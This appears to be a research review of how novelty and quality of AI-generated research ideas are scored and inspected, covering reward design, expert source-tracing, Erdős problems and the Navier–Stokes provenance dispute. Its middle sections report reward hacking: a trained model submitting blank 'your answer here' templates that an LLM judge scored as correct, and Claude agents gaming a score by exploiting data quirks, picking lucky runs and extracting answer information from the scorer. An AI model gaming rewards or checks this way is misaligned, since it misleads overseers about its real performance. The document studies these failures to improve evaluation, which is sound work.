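*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional error as apparently the easiest kind to deal with, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Here the correction is to multiply every score by 0.3. This gives the developer a realistic expectation of the winner but doesn't help to find a better one, because the ranking stays the same.

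### When a few errors are very large

The calculation depends on the errors being normally distributed. Very large errors are then so rare that a top score usually reflects some real novelty as well as luck. If the errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, very large ones are much more common. A top score then probably comes from a huge error, and an idea with a huge error is no more likely than any other to be new.

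For example, suppose a literature search fails for one idea in 100, regardless of how new the idea is, and each failure produces a higher score than any properly scored idea can get. In a batch of 100 ideas, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure, and the top-scoring idea is then only about average in novelty. The expected gain falls from 0.75 to about 0.3. In a batch of 1,000, a failure is almost certain. If the failures vary widely in size, the idea with the largest failure scores highest and hardly any gain remains, so the developer would have done better to generate fewer ideas. With normal errors, the gain would have risen to nearly 1.

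*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that when a proxy's errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A fairly high score can still come from real novelty, while the very highest scores come almost entirely from errors. Most novelty scores have a maximum, so they can't follow a power law exactly, but errors can still produce many of the top scores.

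These calculations describe filtering. Training can turn a rare error into a common one.

### A model that left its answers blank

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose methods for answering research questions. A language model had extracted the questions from papers accepted by two machine-learning conferences. An LLM judge saw the question, the proposal and the paper's abstract, and gave a reward of 1 if the proposal contained the paper's core method and 0 otherwise. The researchers rewarded similarity because language models detect it more reliably than novelty. This reward, like the one used to train GIANTS-4B, would go to a copy of the published idea.

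During training, the model earned undeserved rewards in several ways. Some proposals were far too long, some were very specific but irrelevant, and some were so vague that they could have described many methods. The model also submitted a template with a phrase such as "your answer here" in place of a proposal. The judge, which had been given the abstract, filled in the missing proposal in its own reasoning, found that it matched the abstract, and gave the template a score of 1.

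The average reward stayed near zero for the first six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and levelled off near 1 by the eleventh. Anyone watching only the average reward would have thought the training had succeeded. Salimi and colleagues found the problem by reading outputs that had received full marks, and then modified the judge.

### The stricter judge

Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 sets of instructions for the judge, along with several designs. The final version uses three copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Two act as analysts, who break the abstract and the proposal into their technical parts and debate whether the core method is the same. The third reads the debate and gives a strict yes-or-no verdict.

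To compare designs, seven experts labelled 177 proposals from earlier training runs, including some that had hacked the reward. In the table, precision is the share of rewarded proposals that the experts considered real matches, and recall is the share of real matches that the judge rewarded.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| One model, one verdict | 0.85 | 0.49 |
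| Simulated conference review of novelty | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The final judge misses 70% of the real matches. Salimi and colleagues accept this because they think rewarding a hack does more harm than failing to reward a good idea. That seems right for training, since a model can learn to exploit a false reward, while a missed reward only slows its learning.

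They also call the final design "foolproof", which the evidence does not support. The published figures imply that it gave positive verdicts to only about 17 of the 177 proposals in each run. Even if it were typically wrong in one in ten of its positive verdicts, it would have about a 17% chance of making no mistakes on 17 proposals. The researchers also used the same 177 proposals to choose between designs, so the winner's perfect precision is probably partly luck. Versions with four or six analysts also had perfect precision, but a version with three scored 0.96, which suggests that small differences between the designs mean little.

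### Does resistance to known hacks carry over to new ones?

The main problem is that the 177 proposals came from models trained against earlier judges, so they show only whether the final judge resists hacks that worked on those judges. A larger sample would not solve this, because a model trained against the final judge will be rewarded for finding that judge's own weaknesses, and proposals collected beforehand may include no examples of them. A more convincing test would train several new models against the final judge for a long time, then have experts read a random selection of the proposals that judge rewarded.

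Salimi and colleagues had experts rate the trained model's ideas, which is an indirect test. Doctoral students supplied 30 open research questions, and experts scored anonymised ideas from 1 to 5. The table shows three of the seven methods compared.

| Source of ideas | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| Model trained to imitate 80 published ideas | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
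| Model trained with the debate reward | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |

Judging by the scores, the final model was producing real ideas, which experts found more novel than the original model's. However, the final model wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it picked as most novel, so the improvement reflects both training and selection. When a language model scored ideas for one set of conference questions, this selection accounted for about a quarter of the gain in novelty. The experts rated the original model's ideas more feasible, although the paper claims an improvement on all three measures.

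These ratings are moderately good evidence that the old hacks had not become dominant, but they are little help in predicting whether a new hack would appear with a stronger model or more training.

### Nine agents and one score

The April 2026 study of weak-to-strong training gives a reason to expect new hacks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The setup imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents worked separately but shared their findings and code. Their score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

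PGR = (result of the method − result of the weak model) / (result of training on correct answers − result of the weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model is right 80% of the time after training on correct answers, the gap between them is 20 points. A method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of those points, so its PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so some of that score may come from selecting attempts that did well on the test data by luck.

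Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, explains how the researchers kept the agents from all pursuing nearly identical ideas. They gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as examining the model's internal workings or changing the weight of different training examples. Agents in a comparison run without these starting points soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own answers. They made much less progress, although their best score was still almost three times the human one. In early trials, agents given a list of specific ideas written by Claude also did much worse than agents given vague directions, partly because the list concentrated on a few approaches.

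The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. The other method tested reached 0.75 on maths but did worse than the weak model on code. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked.

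The agents also gamed the score. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, selected lucky runs, extracted information about the correct answers from the scoring system, and found ways to solve a task without the weak model's help. The researchers had designed the tasks to resist such tricks but had not predicted any of these. When the researchers patched the setup, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

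Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries. But testing on separate, harder problems would not have caught them all, because some methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also scored well on those problems. Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets. Requiring novelty probably wouldn't have helped much, because a way to cheat can be as original as a way to solve the problem.

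These agents searched for a high score but were not trained on it, so the model did not learn the hacks. The hacks are still a reason to be less confident in the final judge than Salimi and colleagues are. Fixing every known hack is useful, but it is weak evidence that no others remain, particularly when a more capable system is searching than the one that found the earlier hacks.

### Training on the results of experiments

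A reward can also reduce the variety of ideas without any cheating. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns the result. They then used the results as rewards to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, to propose better ideas. The two tasks were to improve a program that trains a small language model and to improve a method for teaching a model maths.

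The average result improved on both tasks, but the best result in each round of training did not. On the maths task, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds. This was still below the unmodified program's 48.0%, partly because ideas whose code failed to run counted as zero.

On the other task, the model increasingly proposed the same two changes. One replaced a standard way of rescaling a network's internal values with another, and the other averaged the network's parameters during training. These two changes accounted for 51 of 128 ideas in the first round and 119 (93%) by the end. The model also spent less time reasoning before it proposed an idea. Early in the model's training, the ideas with the longest reasoning had more often failed to run than those with the shortest, so Si and colleagues suspect that it learned to avoid complicated ideas.

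The reward formula made this very likely, because whether an idea ran affected its reward much more than how large an improvement it led to. An idea that ran earned 1 divided by the trained model's loss (its error). The unmodified program had a loss of 3.255, which would earn 0.307. In a separate search with stronger models, the best method had a loss of 3.141, which would earn 0.318, only about 4% more. If the code for an idea that good failed even one time in 20, the idea would earn less on average than a change with no effect.

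*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) reports different explanations of this collapse from two language models. Claude Opus 4.5 attributed it to the training objective, while GPT-OSS-120B attributed it to the system's failure to carry out complicated ideas. Both explanations are probably partly right. A more reliable system would remove much of the penalty for complexity, but the training would still favour repeating whichever idea had the best average result.

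Si and colleagues tried a few remedies on the maths task. Penalising ideas for sharing words with those from the previous round kept the wording varied, but the results were not clearly better than those of ordinary training. Rewarding longer outputs kept the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward did not rise. The researchers ended these trials early, so the remedies might have worked with more time or different settings.

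Searching with the same kind of feedback, without training the model that proposed the ideas, worked better. The system showed a model earlier successful ideas and asked for both variations on them and completely new ideas. Within ten rounds, the best accuracy on the maths task reached 69.4%. On the other task, the time needed to train the small language model to a set standard fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. These results show that the feedback was good enough to find improvements. They do not prove that search is better than training, because the search used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all stronger than the model in the training experiment.

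Neither approach tested whether the ideas were new. Si and colleagues noticed that several of the ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, even though the models had not searched the literature.

### Rewards for novelty in human science

Human researchers face similar pressures. Journals tend to prefer new and positive results, and researchers need publications to get jobs and grants. Critics have blamed these incentives for some of the unreliable findings in fields such as psychology and medicine.

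Selection alone can produce many false findings, even if every researcher is honest. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If their tests detect 80% of true effects and give a false positive for 5% of the rest, they will get 80 true findings and 45 false ones. If journals prefer more surprising hypotheses and only 20 of the 1,000 are true, the same tests will produce 16 true findings and 49 false ones, so the share of positive findings that are false rises from 36% to 75%.

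Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues that when an evaluator can't observe quality directly, people shift their effort towards whatever the evaluator measures and away from valuable work it doesn't measure. She applies this argument to AI review of papers, including the checks for rigour that reformers have proposed in response to failed replications.

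Replication is a useful check, but Hullman points out that experts disagree about what it shows. A false result can replicate if every study has the same flaw, such as test answers that have leaked into a model's training data, and a real effect can fail to replicate if the studies are too small. Rewarding replication instead of novelty would therefore change which errors go undetected, and might discourage early work on promising ideas that are not yet reliable.

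The comparison with human science is limited because scientists usually care about more than publication, and colleagues may notice if their results keep failing. A model in training responds only to the reward, and can adapt to a flaw in it much faster than a profession can. Hullman doubts that anyone can build an automated reviewer that can't be gamed. She recommends that designers state what each measure is supposed to indicate, when it is likely to fail and how researchers may change their behaviour in response.

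## What do specialists find when they inspect AI research outputs?

Salimi and colleagues did not discover that their model was submitting blank templates until they read its outputs. Other specialists who have examined AI-generated research have found proposals that match earlier papers step by step, well-known techniques labelled as new, and solutions to supposedly open problems that mathematicians had solved decades earlier. They have also confirmed some real discoveries, especially in mathematics.

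### Looking for the source of a proposal

Reviewers of AI proposals usually rate how novel each one seems. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts in natural language processing to assume that each document was plagiarised and look for its source. The 50 documents, all written by language models, were 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the system from Si and colleagues' 2024 study, four example proposals that Si and colleagues had published, and ten example papers from the AI Scientist.

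For the new proposals, the experts named topics they knew well, received five proposals on each and chose three to examine. They scored each document's similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the method corresponded one-to-one with methods in one or two earlier papers. A 4 meant a significant part of it came from two or three papers without credit. Whenever an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed.

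The source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%), including seven 5s. Including cases in which the authors could not be reached raises the total to 18 (36%). With only 50 documents, the confirmed share of 24% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 37%. The 14 examples that developers had chosen to publish did no better than the 36 new proposals. Five of the 14 had confirmed scores of 4 or 5, compared with seven of the 36.

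One of the published examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposes a way to estimate how confident a language model is in its answers. Each part of the method appears in a 2023 paper under a different name. For example, the 2023 paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" becomes a "resonance graph". The 2023 paper's authors confirmed the match, which the expert reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed.

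Telling experts to assume plagiarism may have made them too ready to find it. Source authors lowered four of the scores by two points or more, and they may also have been inclined to see their own work in a proposal. The experts could also have chosen proposals they already recognised. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. More importantly, nobody searched for the sources of human proposals in the same way, so the study can't show that language models copy more than researchers do.

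The 24% also includes mixtures of two or three papers, which may be unoriginal but can still be new under the patent test for anticipation. The seven documents that scored 5 (14%) give a closer count of the ideas that were not new. This count does not distinguish methods the model copied from methods it arrived at independently.

### Why automatic detectors missed the sources

The system that produced the new proposals checks their novelty by searching Semantic Scholar and comparing each proposal with the ten most similar papers. This check removes only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such checks miss so much, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as disguised proposals, then tested how often two language models detected the copying.

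| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and the model's own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when given the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. If they recognised sources they found themselves as well as those they were given, Claude's searches must have found the source about 58% of the time and GPT-4o's about 77%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had written the disguises.

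Two other tools did worse. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers by meaning and keyword, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 disguised papers that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. On the documents with confirmed scores of 4 or 5, OpenScholar suggested the true source once and Turnitin never did. All the disguised proposals were copies, so the test could not measure false alarms.

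In Liu and colleagues' audit, the same novelty check used a newer model and received a pool of related papers, and it rejected almost every idea, old or new. A stricter check does not help much if its search misses the most relevant paper.

### Known techniques labelled as new

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the AI Scientist on reducing the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. The AI Scientist needs starting ideas, so they supplied two that they knew were not really new. It generated ten more and labelled all 12 as novel.

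At least four of the 12 were established techniques. One was micro-batching, which the AI Scientist had proposed itself. Another was one of the starting ideas, e-fold cross-validation, a recent method for testing models with less computation. Beel and colleagues blame the system's reliance on matching keywords. That can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier papers on e-fold cross-validation use that exact name and are available on Semantic Scholar. The system must have either failed to search for the name or misjudged the results.

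The inspection also found errors that a novelty score would not reveal. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. In the e-fold experiment, the program was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The AI Scientist's own reviewing program recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the most serious faults that the researchers found. The test was small and used one topic, one dataset and GPT-4o as the underlying model.

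The AI Scientist has changed since then. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists* (2026) describes the first version as following four fixed stages and the second as exploring many branches of experiments. The second version no longer needs the code template that Beel and colleagues spent about 15 hours preparing. The developers submitted three of the second version's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, and reviewers scored one above the acceptance threshold. This score suggests that the papers have improved, but the reviewers were not asked to look for a hidden source.

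At least one idea from the first version may have been ahead of published work. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the system's developers recall that after they released their paper, a human researcher independently pursued and published one of the system's more creative ideas. This is a single anecdote and does not rule out an older source for the idea, but it suggests that a system can produce new ideas even when its novelty labels are unreliable.

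### The 2.2 million predicted crystals

Specialists can also question what a count of new results means. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (November 2023), Merchant and Cubuk announced that GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, had found 2.2 million new crystals, and described 380,000 (about 17%) as stable. An unstable crystal can decompose, so chemists can't use it. GNoME's predictions relied on existing databases, machine learning and physics calculations of whether a structure would be stable.

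In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the AI-proposed compounds for novelty, credibility and usefulness. They found "scant evidence" of any that had all three. A new compound may have a new crystal structure, or it may just be a new combination of elements in a familiar structure. They also point out that only some new compounds lead to useful materials.

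Their criticism does not mean that the crystals were already known, because hundreds of thousands of compounds could be missing from every database and still be of little interest to chemists. The disagreement is partly about what should count as a discovery. Calculating a compound's stability can help chemists decide whether it is credible, but it can't show that the compound is useful or differs from known ones in a way that matters.

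### Separating old solutions from new proofs

The Erdős problems provide the longest public record of people checking AI results for novelty. In 2023, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started the website that lists them. Its "solved" column already mixed new and old results before AI systems became involved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems moved from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of them had been solved years earlier.

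In October 2025, OpenAI researchers said that a GPT model had "found" solutions to open problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* explains that the model had found existing solutions in the literature rather than producing new proofs. The searches were still useful. After ChatGPT located a solution to one problem, two mathematicians used it to find lost solutions to nine others and partial solutions to 11 more, Scientific American reports. Old solutions are easy to overlook because the papers containing them may not mention Erdős.

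Users of AI tools soon made the opposite mistake and took an old result for a new one. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed this was the first time a language model had autonomously solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto said he had now made this mistake twice and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

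People who track the Erdős problems now check how closely a proof's argument resembles earlier work, as well as whether the proof is correct and whether somebody has already solved the problem. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of problem 728 in January 2026 was correct and apparently new, but Tao, a mathematician who has done much of the tracking, wrote that people had found similar results proved by similar methods. He added that in most earlier cases a solution had later turned up in the literature. Tao called the solution to problem 281 later that month "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Earlier proofs may have influenced the answer, but he judged its argument "rather different", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

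Tao also keeps a public list of AI contributions, with warnings about how to read it. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, and one that has been open for 50 years may never have received serious attention. Failed attempts tend to go unreported. A database of attempts showed success rates of only 1% to 2% in January 2026.

### How many of the solutions are new?

In the first few months, old solutions far outnumbered new ones. Scientific American reports that by early 2026, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mostly by searching the literature. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reports at least two original and valid proofs. The counts can also change. Quanta Magazine gives four new solutions instead of five for the Google DeepMind-led project on 700 problems described earlier, presumably because someone found a previous solution to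 one of them.

New results became more common later in the year. In May 2026, another DeepMind team announced that its system had resolved nine of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture followed the same month. Nine mathematicians commented on that result, and one, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper for publication in a leading journal if a human had written it. In early August, Bloom's website listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open, but the solved total includes problems that people solved without AI.

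Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a better guide to recent progress on hard problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, asked Bloom to select problems that were still open in August 2026 and whose solutions would be worth publishing in a high-level journal. The test contains 68 conjectures written in Lean. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems at this level.

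By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved. This count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, so they could not have learned these solutions in training. A forgotten older proof could still exist, but this is less likely for problems an expert chose partly because many people in the field would care about them.

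The record shows that AI systems can produce new mathematics, and that early claims of novelty are often wrong. Inspection can correct such claims quickly when the problem is precisely stated and many people know where to look. Most other fields lack one or both of these advantages.

### Researchers grading agents on their own questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an AI agent. The agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so had already spent months on the questions, graded the results.

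One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that no longer resemble the data it is suited to. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and internet access. The researchers set the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

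| Paper | Quality (of 4) | Clarity (of 4) | Significance (of 4) | Originality (of 4) | Overall (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Tabular data | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The authors clearly rejected both papers. The inspectors objected mostly to poor evidence, and a lack of originality was not the personas paper's main weakness. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, called the experiments "bizarre" and said the agent seemed to have hand-picked its main examples. The agent working on tabular data tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called a huge leap. Nguyen also found no original positive contribution and named two earlier papers that covered much the same material.

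The agents' first ideas were better than their final papers. Both reviewers found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents abandoned these ideas for less ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. A novelty score based only on the initial proposals would have missed this problem.

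Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They repeatedly asked for feedback from AI reviewers, who raised many of the same problems as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding qualifications instead of designing better experiments. They handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments with little help. Their literature reviews also impressed the human reviewers. The tabular-data paper had 36 references, compared with a median of five for the AI Scientist papers that Beel and colleagues examined.

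Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The new run used a more realistic dataset but also produced no novel contribution. Getting the same result twice makes it less likely that the original was due to one model or one set of tools. The study is still limited by having only two research questions.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. These biases could have lowered the scores, but other readers can see faults such as hand-picked examples. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they had failed, which may also have pushed them towards weak negative results.

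Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in Chen and colleagues' study, where it received a score for each method it tried, than in the NeurIPS experiment. There, it had to decide which results would answer the question and when to abandon an approach. The studies differed in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that success on tasks with a clear score may not carry over to research without one.

### What the inspectors had that the scores lacked

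The most useful inspections of novelty identified a specific earlier source that others could check, such as the 2023 paper behind the "resonance graph" proposal or Erdős's 1977 solution. Looking for a source also gives inspectors a reason to keep searching after a proposal seems unfamiliar, when they could stop if they were only rating it.

Field knowledge helps an inspector recognise an old method under a new name, which a search engine might miss without the original terms. It also helps with questions that a literature search can't answer. Cheetham and Seshadri could ask whether a compound was chemically credible, and Nguyen could tell that a few failed attempts did not rule out a whole class of methods.

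Inspection also takes time. Reviewers in the 2024 study spent about half an hour on each proposal, while Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers needed days for each paper, so their study covered only two. The AI Scientist, by contrast, produced papers for about $6 each in Beel and colleagues' test. A group can sometimes find a source faster than any one expert, as happened with problem 333, but only if enough people care about the result.

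These studies do not show how much of the benefit comes from the instruction to find a source, from expertise or from extra time. Gupta and Pruthi emphasise the instruction, but their experts also chose familiar topics and did not review the same set of proposals as the earlier raters. A better test would randomly assign equally qualified experts either to rate a proposal or to look for its source, with the same time limit. It would also include human-written proposals, to measure how often such a search finds close predecessors for ordinary research.

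## What can inspection of an output not settle?

An inspector can trace an idea only to sources they can search. Erdős's 1977 paper was in libraries, but an unpublished draft may exist only on its author's computer and in the author's conversations with a chatbot. In September 2026, outside researchers questioned whether unpublished work they had entered into OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools had helped those companies' models make discoveries.

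Four questions are easy to confuse in such disputes:

- Is the result correct? Experts can often tell from the output, and a computer can check a proof if somebody writes it in a suitable language.
- Had anyone published it? The output tells a searcher what to look for, but the answer is in the literature, and a search can miss it.
- Did anyone already have it without publishing it? Neither the output nor the literature can rule this out.
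- Did the system reach it independently? This is a question about provenance, meaning where the ideas in an output came from. A model that learned a proof from somebody's draft could write exactly the same text as a model that worked it out alone.

An output may occasionally contain clues that reveal its source, such as an unusual mistake repeated from a private draft. The absence of such clues is only weak evidence that the model didn't use a source, because models can easily reword an argument.

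### The forced Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of whether a three-dimensional fluid that obeys them and starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. This is one of the institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems.

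Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes the four routes to the prize. Two require a proof that the flow always stays smooth. The other two require an example of blow-up and allow an outside force to push the fluid. That force must be smooth, so the infinite speed has to come from the fluid's own motion, not from an infinitely hard push.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof that a fluid starting at rest can blow up under an outside force. The proof leaves open whether blow-up can happen without one.

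The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Each agent used the new model and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message its group. Some groups received the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that require proving smoothness, and others received those that require proving blow-up.

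Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, proving that solutions of the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours writing and checking a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

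### What the Lean check establishes

If a Lean file passes without unproved placeholders or extra assumptions, the theorem stated in it is almost certainly true. But as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out, somebody still has to confirm that the theorem matches the intended problem.

Five physicists did this in November for another OpenAI result, on part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the theory behind three of the four known fundamental forces. They checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

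A Lean file that passes does not show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave ChatGPT a false proof, which claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² (at x = 0 this gives −1 instead of 1), and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors.

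Bastounis and colleagues also found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match its written proof. One step in the written proof bounds the derivatives of a function using derivatives of another function up to four orders higher. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to five orders higher, so it proves something weaker. At another step, the Lean code and the written proof reach different bounds by different arguments.

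Lean accepted a complete proof of the theorem that doesn't need the stronger claim, so these mismatches don't cast doubt on the theorem. But they mean the Lean check doesn't show that the written argument is correct, so people still have to read it. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written argument is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

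The researchers also argue that no program could faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is too hard in general. People can still compare a particular proof with its translation, as the three researchers did here.

Even a perfect match would say nothing about provenance, since Lean would accept a copied proof as readily as an original one.

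### Have other mathematicians accepted the proof?

Mathematicians have provisionally accepted the result. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave them confidence in it, subject to further scrutiny. On 10 September, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said the problem "may finally have been resolved". A day later, the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times.

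Clay considers a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and has won general acceptance, so a solution from September could not have qualified by November. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. In early November, mathematicians were still trying to follow the written proof.

### Drafts in Codex

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released their own AI-assisted results, including a proof of blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. The pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project, according to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

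Buckmaster worries that these drafts may have informed OpenAI's model. He and Alpöge had hoped to reach Navier–Stokes by the same route, building on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. He knew of almost nobody else who was trying it, so he was suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used an outside force. He says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the pair's sessions and got no answer. He says that he does not know whether OpenAI used their data, and that he is not accusing anyone.

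The timing leaves the possibility open. Buckmaster dates the pair's Euler result to 15 August, about two weeks before OpenAI began training the new model.

The use of an outside force is weak evidence by itself that the system had seen the pair's drafts. The official problem statement includes the forced versions, and OpenAI says it gave every version to some group of agents. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier work could also have suggested this approach to a system that had never seen the drafts. OpenAI's Euler proof uses no outside force, so it is not simply a copy of the pair's result.

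OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that "no specific user data was accessed". It says it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. De-identified data leaves out names and other details that identify a person, but it can still include the mathematics in a draft.

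These statements are compatible, because an agent can benefit from a draft without opening it if the model was trained on that draft. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran without live access to the web. If both claims are true, an agent probably did not fetch the drafts during the run, but they do not rule out that the model was trained on them.

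OpenAI later made a stronger claim. Hindustan Times reported in November that the company had investigated and ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, "including through training". If this is right, it answers most of his concern. But OpenAI investigated itself, and outsiders can't judge its conclusion without seeing the records behind it. The reported claim also covers only Buckmaster's prompts, although both mathematicians had kept drafts in Codex.

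### Independent of whom?

Even if no draft reached the model, Alpöge and Buckmaster's work influenced OpenAI's effort indirectly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the company tried the Millennium problems because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved one. OpenAI later realised that the rumour it had heard was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. A rumour that a famous problem has been solved is a good reason to use a great deal of computing power on similar problems, even though the rumour contains no mathematics.

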